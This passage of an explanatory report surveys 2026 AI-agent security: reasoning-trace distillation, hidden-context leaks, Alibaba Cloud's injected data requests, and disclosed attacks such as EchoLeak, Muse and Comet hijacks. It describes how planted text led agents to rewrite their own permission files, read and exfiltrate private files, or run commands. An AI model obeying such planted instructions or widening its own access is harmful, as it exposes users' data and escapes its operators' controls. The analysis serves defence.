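Many models also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls these traces a prime target for copying. OpenAI tested their value by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. This result supports OpenAI's decision to hide the traces, although OpenAI ran the experiment itself.

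The operators of the campaign that OpenAI reported in September tried to get the model's hidden reasoning traces. Johnson describes how they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had the model decrypt and transcribe it in another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody broke the encryption or got into a database.

The attack required the model to cooperate and the system to accept protected data outside the conversation it belonged to, much as a badly designed website might accept one user's token in another user's session. OpenAI fixed the system flaw with ordinary code. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's interface now also discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and that separate classifiers check tool requests for leaked reasoning.

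In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The 0.2% rate may understate the risk, because in the experiments on prompt injection, success rates close to zero rose sharply once attackers could adapt.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise their agents, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without the reasoning, the wholesaler could still log every tool request its assistant makes and see that it was about to email the wrong customer, but perhaps not why.

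### Hidden context

Prompt injection can extract an agent's hidden context, but a user may also simply ask for it. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications replaces a narrower entry on leaked system prompts with one called Hidden Context Exposure. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the context that users do not see.

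The harm from a leak depends on what was in the context. OWASP's severity scale for this entry runs from informational to critical. A system prompt that tells the wholesaler's assistant to be polite is of little use to an attacker. A list of the assistant's tools and their parameters helps an attacker write a more precise injection, and a database password in the prompt could give direct access to the customer records.

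OWASP advises developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and to keep secrets out of it. For example, the code of the wholesaler's database tool can hold the password and log in without showing it to the model. This ordinary security principle works even if nobody can stop a model from repeating its instructions.

### The Alibaba Cloud case

In early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted sending agents requests for their hidden context. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose agent managed cloud services through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some calls began to return a long block of English text instead of the expected data.

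The text contained instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the email address in the user's version-control settings, the public IP address and the location of the project's code. The agent was also told to send its task, instructions, limits and permitted tools. The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent sent data. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

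Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that the responses came from its own system. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an agent's very frequent calls, and that it would have used the details only for security. It also said that in future it would take countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer send them as prompts.

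That explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text in reply to a single request, as long as it included the tool's exact identifying string. His earlier heavy use may have got his account or connection flagged. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

Whatever its purpose, the text worked like an indirect prompt injection in a tool result. The developer had checked that the connection had a valid certificate, which proves that a response came from the provider but not that an agent should obey it. Websites also collect details about visitors to detect bots, but the browser limits what a site's script can read. An agent that can open local files and contact outside addresses has no such limit unless its developer adds one.

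### Where classic controls fall short

Providers fight copying with the controls that websites use against scrapers, starting with rate limits. Rate limits work poorly when an attacker has many accounts. The requests that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba average about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send. At the peak of the campaign against OpenAI, the average user sent four prompts in two days.

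Identity checks make accounts harder to get. Anthropic has tightened them for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, the groups whose sign-up routes fraudsters exploited most. However, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks replace accounts as the provider bans them. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Even when a sign-up check confirms a customer's identity, it cannot show how they will use the model's answers.

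Logging is more useful, because a campaign shows up in the combined behaviour of many accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from accounts that share payment methods are suspicious. Providers have an advantage here over makers of ordinary software, because someone distilling a model has to send every request to its provider, whereas someone reverse engineering a program can work on a private copy. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

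Detection still takes time. OpenAI first saw activity on 1 July and did not fully disrupt it until 28 July. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can cancel, answers that a competitor has already collected can't be taken back. Campaigns that use several providers are also harder to spot from any one provider's logs, so the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies compare what they see.

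The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) studies one such method, which changes reasoning traces to hinder the student model's learning. Whether a copier can notice the changes matters because the agencies report that the accused companies already test answers for such defences. A legitimate customer whom the provider wrongly suspects could also get worse answers without knowing it.

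In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba had its requests cut by 99%, about 288,000 requests would remain, nearly twice the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

These controls protect hidden context even less. A rate limit does little when one answer can contain the whole system prompt, and the person asking may be a legitimate user who passes every identity check. A filter that searches replies for the prompt's exact wording will miss a translation or a summary. If the context contained a password, the company can at least replace it and may be able to tell from its database logs whether anyone used it.

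## Published cases of privilege escalation, session hijacking and tool abuse

Researchers have used AI agents in commercial products to read other people's conversations, take over accounts and obtain internal documents. The model's role ranged from essential to none. In two of the most serious disclosures of 2026, at Google and Meta, the researchers exploited classic vulnerabilities without having to deceive a model. The agents still made the damage worse because they held private conversations and credentials.

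### Permission to edit one chatbot

An attacker can escalate privileges through an agent by misusing either the agent's own rights or its user's. A company can look for excessive rights in the agent's account by comparing them with the rights of the people who may use or edit the agent. Misuse of a user's rights is harder to anticipate because every permission may be set correctly.

*Rogue Agent*, published by the security company Varonis on 7 July 2026, describes a misuse of agents' own permissions in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Developers can add their own code to a Dialogflow chatbot, for example to check what a user has typed. Google ran this code for all chatbots in a customer's cloud project in one shared environment, which the customer could not inspect.

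Custom code from any chatbot could overwrite a system file in that environment that processed every chatbot's custom code. Someone with permission to edit a single chatbot could therefore replace the file and interfere with every chatbot in the project that used custom code. In its own test project, Varonis could read whole conversations, send them to an outside server and make a chatbot display any message, such as a request to log in again.

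If the wholesaler had run one chatbot for delivery times and another for payment problems, a contractor allowed to edit only the first could have read customers' bank details in the second.

The attacker's code produced false messages that looked as if the model had written them, but the model had no part in this attack. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts the flaw with the many that work by fooling a model, and adds that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone with a stolen developer account. One agent's code misused the other agents' rights because nothing separated the agents, which is an old problem on shared servers.

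Varonis also found that the same environment could connect to any address on the internet, which bypassed a Google Cloud control meant to keep data inside a customer's protected services. The environment could also reach the metadata service, which issues cloud credentials and is a common target of SSRF. The credentials Varonis obtained belonged to an account with few rights, so they were of limited use.

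Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished fixing the flaw in June. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company knew of no customer compromise and that customers did not need to do anything (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). But according to Varonis, both companies recommend that customers review past changes to their chatbots.

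The two statements are compatible if Google meant only that customers had nothing to install. But a customer who wants to rule out an earlier attack has little to examine. The logs did not record the overwritten file, and an attacker could restore the chatbot's visible code afterwards, so a record of the edit itself might be the only trace. The flaw also never received a CVE number, so studies that count vulnerability records won't include it.

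Other disclosures about Dialogflow follow the same pattern. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in how Dialogflow handled webhooks, which are a chatbot's calls to other services. Developers who could edit webhooks could extend their rights from one chatbot to the project, until Google fixed the flaw in February 2025. The security company Tenable found that some Dialogflow tools ran under a Google-managed account with broad permissions. Anyone who could edit the tools could use that account to start cloud services they had no permission to start themselves.

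Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) describes a missing authorisation check when users import playbooks, the workflows that a chatbot follows. The flaw was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity because it could let a user with certain roles take over the whole project. Google patched it in March 2026.

In all four cases, someone with permission to change a chatbot could do much more than that. Tenable's case is the closest to Hardy's confused deputy, because an account with broad authority acted on choices made by someone who lacked that authority. Unit 42 demonstrated a related problem on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building agents, where an agent's tool exposed the credentials of a Google-managed account. Google has since changed how developers deploy such agents.

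Mistakes of this kind do more damage when an application holds many credentials. After auditing an AI assistant, the security consultancy SRLabs noted that such applications legitimately need access to documents, calendars and identity tokens. A leak of the server's settings can then give an attacker access to systems well beyond the application. The audited organisation has fixed the flaws. SRLabs recommends checking configuration and credentials before testing for prompt injection.

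### Agents that change their own permissions

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, who also found the Copilot memory flaw, disclosed an attack on the coding agent Amp in which the model played an essential part. Planted text could get Amp to edit the settings file of the code editor it worked in. Those settings also controlled which commands and MCP servers Amp could use, so the agent could give itself access to new ones and then run the attacker's commands. The disclosure was one of a series by Rehberger that Willison summarises in *The Summer of Johann*.

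Amp's developers fixed the flaw. The classic weakness was that the program could rewrite its own permissions. A rule denying Amp access to the file that stored them would have blocked the rest of the attack even when the injection worked.

Rehberger's attack on Devin, another coding agent, required no change of settings because Devin already had a tool for opening a network port to the internet. A planted instruction could trigger the tool, and an attacker could then target the exposed server. This is a simple case of excessive agency, because few coding tasks require an agent to open its machine to the internet without asking permission.

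A user's approval can also cover something the user has never seen. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw in a product that isolates coding agents from the rest of a developer's computer. A supplier could send a malicious update to an agent kit that the developer had already approved, and the new version could redirect the developer's API keys to the supplier's server. Docker has fixed the flaw. MCP servers that change after approval pose the same problem.

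Other software on the same computer can also use an agent's permissions. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers built a browser extension that could hijack the AI features of five products based on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Some of the demonstrations gave access to files, sensors and browser data. A browser normally limits an extension to the permissions the user has granted, but the extension can get around that limit if an assistant with broader permissions accepts its commands as the user's.

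### Classic session theft

A stolen login to an ordinary website gives the thief whatever that site holds, while a stolen agent session can also include a long conversation history, saved memories and access to every connected account.

Session hijacking on an agent platform can rely on an ordinary application flaw, with no model involved. *CVE-2026-30950 Allows Chat Session Hijacking In AutoGPT* (Walker, 2026) describes such a flaw in AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents. Any logged-in user who knew the identifier of someone else's chat session could take it over with one request, gaining the full conversation and locking out the owner. The server did not check who owned the session, the same error as in the case of the student who changes a submission number in an address. AutoGPT's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.6.51 of the backend.

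In September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a way to steal session tokens from the Mac version of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026), a hidden setting determined where Muse sent dictated requests. Any program running under the user's account could change it to send them to an attacker, along with the user's session token.

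With the token, Wardle could read the account's chat history and send Muse commands on other devices. He had it report the exact location of his own iPhone and scan for nearby Bluetooth devices. He could also add instructions to a dictated request, and Muse treated them as the user's own words. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them by itself.

The attack only works if the attacker can already run code on the Mac, although Wardle said that tricking a user into entering one command would be enough. That requirement matters because malware can do a good deal of harm without an AI assistant. But macOS normally stops one app from reading another's files or using the microphone, and Muse had permissions that ordinary malware lacks. Wardle called it "trivial to turn Muse into the ultimate backdoor". He published without telling Meta first, and Meta then released what he called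 a "fix" (the quotation marks are his).

### The web page that took over Muse

An attack disclosed two months later gained much deeper access to the same product and required no malware on the user's computer. Meta had launched Muse on 8 September 2026 with several layers of protection. Each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a cloud server. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off area of that machine. The passwords and tokens for connected accounts are outside the container, as is Sentinel, a layer that inspects everything the agent sends out and can ask the user for approval.

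The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) quotes the Muse team's explanation that it "designed the system to assume the agent may be under attack". On 20 November, the security company NebuSec showed that one hostile web page could get through all of these layers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, breaks the chain into three flaws:

1. Muse has a built-in browser for jobs such as turning a web page into a PDF. A flaw in it let a hostile page run code inside the container during the conversion.
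2. Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests. Conversations and memories could therefore leave for an outside server without an approval prompt.
3. A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let the code break out of the container. It then had full control of the virtual machine, including the stored credentials and Sentinel itself.

The first two flaws were enough to copy a user's private chats. NebuSec could also alter the chats and memories. The third flaw gave it a way into connected accounts. The researchers did not break into the server running the virtual machine or into other users' machines.

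Muse had to open the page, but the attacker didn't have to persuade its model to do anything harmful. Cornelißen stresses that the attack came through a browser rather than a prompt. A model that ignored every planted instruction would have been just as exposed. Neither this attack nor the Google case depended on a manipulated model, so neither is a combined attack in the strict sense.

The attack still had the same effect as session hijacking. NebuSec reached the conversations and accounts from inside the machine, so it did not need to steal a login token. As with Copilot, logging out would not remove a false memory.

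NebuSec says that each of Muse's controls worked as designed. This is hard to reconcile with the second flaw, in which the Sentinel checkpoint put outgoing requests in the wrong category and so failed at its main job. The claim fits the container better, because the container always relied on the kernel it shared with the rest of the machine. Cornelißen points out that Sentinel ran in the same virtual machine as the agent, so anyone who took control of the machine also controlled the checkpoint. A checkpoint on a separate machine would be harder to bypass.

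NebuSec says the Muse team fixed all the flaws before publication. Meta had not confirmed this or otherwise commented when the first reports appeared. The demonstration affected no real users, but NebuSec does not say whether anyone had exploited the flaws before they were fixed.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that Meta urgently repaired a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. The flaw was in the outer boundary that later held against NebuSec in November. In September, Deccan Chronicle carried a Reuters story, *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), about another flaw, which could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme.

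### Scripts in a model's answer

Some newer attacks on sessions use the model to deliver a script. An AI assistant gives stored cross-site scripting another path from the database to the page, because it reads stored text and repeats it in its answers. Developers who encode every customer name on ordinary pages may forget to do the same in the chat window, where the text seems to come from their own system.

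*How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, by the researcher ferreiraklet, describes such a chain in a product that many businesses share. The server did not check who owned a business record, so he could rename someone else's business. When a user asked about that business, the assistant included the name in its answer, and the page rendered the answer as HTML. A script in the name could then run in the user's browser and steal the session token.

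The model correctly answered a question about the business and repeated the name it found, without needing to follow a planted instruction. Training against prompt injection would therefore help little, but encoding the answer would stop the script. An ownership check would also have stopped this particular attack, but a script could still arrive another way, such as in the name of a business whose owner wants to attack the product's support staff.

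In an audit of another application, Quarkslab, a French security company, gained administrator access by combining prompt injection with ordinary web flaws. The application did not limit the number of prompts, so the testers could send many and study the answers. Its chat window also displayed formatted text from the model, including images from outside addresses. These ordinary flaws let the injected text have an effect beyond the conversation.

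Terminals (the windows for typed commands), like browsers, interpret some of the text they display. PentesterLab (2026) summarises an attack that starts with instructions hidden in a spreadsheet. A command-line assistant reads the file and prints a special sequence of characters, which the terminal treats as a control code. Because the model doesn't run a command or call a tool, a company that monitors only its agent's tool calls would not detect the attack. The assistant therefore has to strip control codes from the model's answers before printing them.

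### Forged requests

The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes an attack that closely resembles cross-site request forgery. In one Windows configuration, NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw used a model running on the user's own computer, and the model's interface did not require a login.

A hostile web page could reach the agent's local interface through DNS rebinding, an old technique that makes a browser treat a local service as part of the attacker's website. The page could then plant instructions that change how the model behaves in later work, long after the user has closed the page. The method of entry was conventional, and requiring a credential would have stopped it, but the lasting effect on the model's behavior is new.

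Agents that operate a browser weaken the usual defence against cross-site request forgery, an unpredictable token that a site puts in its own pages. An agent in the user's logged-in browser can open a bank's real page, fill in the form and submit it with the correct token. If an attacker used planted text to make the agent start a transfer, it would look like any other transfer to the bank.

Researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated similar attacks on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. In one, according to BeyondMachines, Comet used the victim's active session to get into the password manager 1Password. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that Perplexity addressed the underlying problem before the disclosure in March 2026. 1Password added protections, including ways to disable automatic sign-in and to require explicit confirmation before it fills in credentials.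 Confirmation can stop attacks that a token does not, as long as the agent cannot click the button itself.

### Conversations with an uninvited participant

MCP connections can use session identifiers. If the server accepts the identifier as proof of identity, an attacker who steals it can make requests as the user, just as on a website. If the server sends the results of those requests to the original client, the attacker might also get text into the user's model context.

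A server that also checks the caller's credential each time can recognise a request from the wrong user even if the identifier is correct.

An attacker may also tamper with messages on their way to the agent. In *ToolJack*, the security company Preamble studied the connection between Anthropic's Claude Desktop and the browser extension through which Claude reads and operates web pages. The two exchange messages through a relay server. Preamble inserted false messages, so the agent worked from fabricated tool results.

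Unlike ordinary indirect injection, this attack does not require the attacker to wait for the agent to open a poisoned page. It is more like the planted data that Choi and colleagues studied, where false information appears in a place the agent trusts. It is easier to fix than either, because software on both ends can sign each message and tie the connection to a particular device, which lets them detect messages inserted by a third party.

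Signatures do not help if one of the legitimate participants is hostile. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant asks a supplier's agent for a price, and the agent responds with questions about other suppliers' offers before it answers. Every message is authentic, but the assistant still has to determine which questions belong to the task, so this is prompt injection again, with an attacker who can adapt each message to the last reply.

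An outsider can sometimes join a conversation without any session identifier. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data security company, built an attack chain called ChatMate against a widely used enterprise assistant and announced it for the Black Hat conference in 2026. A single malicious document let the attacker send prompts to the assistant and read what it read. Rubrik describes the attack as nearly impossible to detect. That is a security vendor's judgment, but it is plausible because the victim's own assistant carries out the attacker's prompts in the victim's own session.

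### How permitted tools add up to a leak

Attackers can abuse an agent's tools even when none of the tools is flawed. An agent can leak data if it has access to private information, reads text from outsiders and can send data out, a combination security researchers call the lethal trifecta. Each part may be necessary and correctly configured, but together they let an outsider write an instruction that gets the agent to find private data and send it out through an ordinary function.

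EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-known example. Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot and disclosed it in June 2025. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. The email's instructions were written as if for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter.

The attack took effect only when the victim asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the email together with internal documents, and the model followed the planted instructions. Its answer included an image whose address contained confidential information. The victim's browser sent that information out when it tried to load the image, without a click from the victim.

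Two conventional safeguards should have stopped the attack. Copilot removed links to outside addresses from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The page also allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would pass a request on to an outside address. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said no customers had been affected.

The wholesaler's assistant has the same three parts, and so did the Comet browser. In another attack that BeyondMachines describes, instructions in a calendar invitation led Comet to search the folders on the victim's computer, read sensitive files and send their contents to an attacker's server.

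| Agent | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | The user's mail and internal documents | An email | The address of an image that the browser loads |
| Comet | Files on the user's computer | A calendar invitation | The address of a web page that the agent opens |
| The wholesaler's assistant | The customer database | The shared mailbox | The mail tool |

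Only the wholesaler's assistant has a tool meant for sending messages. In EchoLeak, data leaked when an answer was displayed, and in Comet, the agent used the same browsing function to read the files and send them. A company that looks only for tools with "send" in their description would miss both. By letting its agent open local files, Comet also dropped a long-standing restriction that stops ordinary web pages from browsing a visitor's folders.

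Removing any of the three parts prevents the leak but usually makes the assistant less useful. A sales team has little use for an assistant that cannot read outside email, or for one that cannot see customer records. Blocking the route by which data leaves often removes the least usefulness. For example, Copilot can answer questions well without loading images from the internet.

Microsoft has blocked routes for getting data out one at a time, but Rehberger's memory attack on Copilot used another. The Hacker News mentions two further attacks by Varonis, Reprompt and SearchLeak, that stole data from Copilot products after a single click. It also mentions ForcedLeak, in which the security company Noma hid instructions in a Salesforce web form to extract customer data. Like the wholesaler's mailbox, the form was meant to accept text from strangers.

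In other cases the tool itself is at fault. Intelligibberish describes a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, in the shell tool of MS-Agent, a framework for building agents. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the tool run their code on the machine. A developer can fix this flaw by repairing the tool, whereas EchoLeak relied on gaps in several safeguards rather than a single faulty tool.

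### The retailer's shopping assistant

Anyone who visits a retailer's website can try to exploit these problems in its shopping assistant. In July 2026, SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reported that the security company Rein Security had linked five weaknesses in a major retailer's assistant, which together could let an attacker bypass the retailer's security controls.

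Rein told the retailer about the attack chain on 13 March, and it was still open on 16 July, which is a reason to keep public descriptions general. The account comes only from Rein, which sells protection for such systems, and the retailer has not confirmed the details through a repair or a statement.

The attack needed five successive weaknesses, so the retailer could have stopped it by repairing any one of them, without solving prompt injection. The retailer made no repair for four months, which suggests that the obstacle was at least partly organisational. But an attacker may be able to find another weakness to replace a repaired one, as the series of leaks from Copilot illustrates.

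The international rail operator Eurostar is a clearer example of organisational failure. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* says that the security company Pen Test Partners reported problems with Eurostar's chatbot on 11 June 2025 and received no answer. The researchers reached the head of security through LinkedIn almost a month later. Eurostar had apparently outsourced its handling of such reports in the meantime and had no record of theirs. At one point it accused the researchers of blackmail, although it had a public programme for reporting flaws.

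### Why the cases give no rate

A published case proves that an attack was possible against a particular version of a product, and usually explains how. It does not show how many other products have the same flaw or how often attackers use it. Varonis and Google knew of no real attack through Dialogflow, and NebuSec's work on Muse was a laboratory demonstration.

The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers prefer well-known products and security companies gain publicity from striking results. At least four public reports described flaws in Muse within about ten weeks of its launch. Muse may have been unusually weak, or many people may have examined it because it was a new agent from Meta with access to their accounts. Less famous agents could be weaker without anyone having checked. Counting how many of the cases needed a manipulated model would therefore reveal little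 about agents in general.

Case reports also tend not to show how reliable an attack is. A missing ownership check can be exploited the same way every time, so one demonstration against AutoGPT is strong evidence that the next attempt will work. One successful leak from an AI browser is much weaker evidence, because a planted instruction may work only some of the time.

### Old links, new links and repairs

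In the table, an old link is a weakness that could also occur in software without a model, and a new link depends on a model or on what an agent stores. The last column gives one fix that would have stopped the attack as the researchers demonstrated it, though not necessarily every variation. The table omits the retailer's assistant because its flaws were still unfixed in July.

| Case | Old link | New link | Single fix |
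|---|---|---|---|
| Google Dialogflow CX, July 2026 | Shared environment with a system file that any custom code could overwrite | None in the attack itself; the chatbot's apparent authority made false messages convincing | A separate environment for each chatbot |
| Amp, August 2025 | A program could change its own permissions | Planted text led the model to make the change | No write access to the settings file |
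| AutoGPT, May 2026 | No check of who owned a session | None | An ownership check on the server |
| Muse for Mac, September 2026 | Any program could redirect dictation, which included a login token | The token also gave control of an agent with access to other devices and accounts | Sending dictation only to Meta's own addresses |
| Muse in the cloud, November 2026 | Flaws in the browser, the outgoing checkpoint and the kernel | One machine held the agent's conversations, memories and credentials | Converting outside web pages on a separate machine without user data |
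| Shared business product | No ownership check, and unencoded text on a page | The model carried the stored script into its answer | Encoding the model's answers |
| NemoClaw, August 2026 | A local interface without a login, open to DNS rebinding | The forged request left lasting instructions for a model | Requiring a credential |
| Comet and 1Password, March 2026 | An active login that did not require confirmation | Planted text led the agent to use the login | Confirmation by the user outside the agent's control |
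| Comet and local files, March 2026 | A browser function that could open local files | Planted text led the agent to read and send them | No access to local files from the agent |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | A gap in the link filter and an approved service that forwarded requests | The model followed an outsider's email while it had internal documents in its context | No automatic loading of images from addresses in the model's answer |

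## Real attacks, incident counts and expert rankings

Security practitioners rank prompt injection as the greatest risk to language-model applications, yet public records contain few confirmed cases of attackers using it to harm someone. The best-documented real attacks relied on a classic weakness for at least one essential step. The low count is weak evidence that prompt injection is rare, because the count depends heavily on how people collect and sort incidents.

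### Attacks by real adversaries

In July 2025, an attacker got a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker was able to add it to the public source code because an access token in the project's build system had more permissions than it needed. Amazon shipped the prompt in version 1.84.0 and soon withdrew that version. According to Amazon's security bulletin, an error in the attacker's code kept the prompt from running.

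The attacker got in through an ordinary supply-chain compromise, and only the payload was AI-specific. The attacker could have used the same access to ship conventional malware instead. A prompt may be harder for a code scanner to recognise, though, because it is plain English.

The malicious skills for OpenClaw relied even less on AI. In February 2026, Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it examined in OpenClaw's public registry. Most told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually password-stealing malware. This trick is old in software registries, but now an agent also reads the instructions and might recommend the installation to its user or carry it out.

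The same month, prompt injection played a larger part in an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could make the bot run commands. An attacker could then tamper with a cache shared with the release system and obtain the credentials for publishing new versions. Eight days after Khan disclosed the flaw, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on developers' computers. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the attack and used it to get the credentials.

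This was a combined attack with real victims, although the program it installed was not malware. The injection worked only because the bot could run commands and shared a cache with the release system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists what appears to be the same case among the few researcher disclosures that had real consequences. In another 2026 case on that list, a research demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

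OWASP also publishes a round-up of incidents. According to Claw Times, the edition for 1 January to 11 April 2026 covers eight, including a breach of Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits. As in the 2025 espionage campaign, the model was the attackers' tool, and the victims did not need to have an agent. The round-up also includes an exploited flaw in Flowise, a program for building agents, and a supply-chain breach of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to models. Both were attacks on AI software, but neither required manipulating a model.

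### Attack traffic

Traffic measurements count attempted attacks, including those that fail. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, ran decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a program for hosting models. It reported 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, attackers tried to make the servers fetch outside addresses (SSRF). In another, attackers sent harmless questions to find badly configured servers that would pass requests on to commercial models. That campaign produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days from two internet addresses.

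Both campaigns looked for classic weaknesses. But the decoys did not read email or browse the web, so they could not have recorded indirect prompt injection.

Google searched public web pages for planted instructions and reported in April 2026 that malicious ones had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It also found pranks and attempts to influence AI summaries, and judged the attacks unsophisticated. The increase does not show how many agents read these pages or followed the instructions.

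Microsoft's security researchers found ordinary businesses trying to plant memories in AI assistants. The businesses' "Summarize with AI" buttons opened an assistant with a prepared prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. This is memory poisoning outside the laboratory, though for marketing rather than theft. The figures again cover attempts, whether or not they worked.

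### OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP based its earlier lists for language-model applications on the judgment of practitioners. For the edition of 4 August 2026, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the list's founder, Steve Wilson, 6,639 of the incidents had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort. OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incidents one quarter, so that one unusual year of data could not override the vote.

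| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top on incidents |
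| Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | 8 | |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | |

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but eleventh or lower on incidents, so its weighted average rank would be at least 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agree on sensitive information, which presumably means it ranked second in both. Its average would then be 2, placing it above prompt injection. Since prompt injection stayed first, OWASP must have combined the results in some other way, perhaps using the number of votes for each risk. Prompt injection's first place therefore depends on the voters.

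The evidence for moving excessive agency to third is stronger, because both expert judgment and the incident record support it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said the two "agree most clearly" on this point, in a comment published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which is responsible for the list.

Many of the people behind the list know AI security well, but they also benefit commercially when customers worry about it. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security company. The project's new sponsors in September included F5 and WitnessAI, which sell security products.

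### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to good defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this the "defense effect", according to Invicti.

Strong defences could produce a low incident count, and recent models do resist simple attacks much better than older ones. A company may also limit an agent's permissions enough that a successful injection does no damage worth reporting. But people at OWASP describe the defences as weak. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect their attacks. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called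 prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

The argument is also hard to disprove, because its supporters could take a high incident count as evidence of serious risk and a low one as evidence that teams are working hard to contain it. A better test would compare organisations that use similar agents but defend them differently, or count the attacks that defences blocked. Most of that information is in companies' private logs.

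A simpler explanation for the shortage of prompt injection is that OWASP drew much of its evidence from vulnerability databases. These databases favour flaws in a product's code over injections that exploit a company's own settings, and an entry can count as an incident even if nobody has exploited the flaw. We would therefore expect to see few prompt injections in the evidence even without good defences.

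Providers can also fix flaws in hosted services without leaving a public record. The Dialogflow flaw, for example, never received a CVE number. This explanation is less specific to prompt injection, because providers can fix classic flaws on their own servers just as quietly. It would lower prompt injection's rank only if injection is more common in hosted products than the other risks are.

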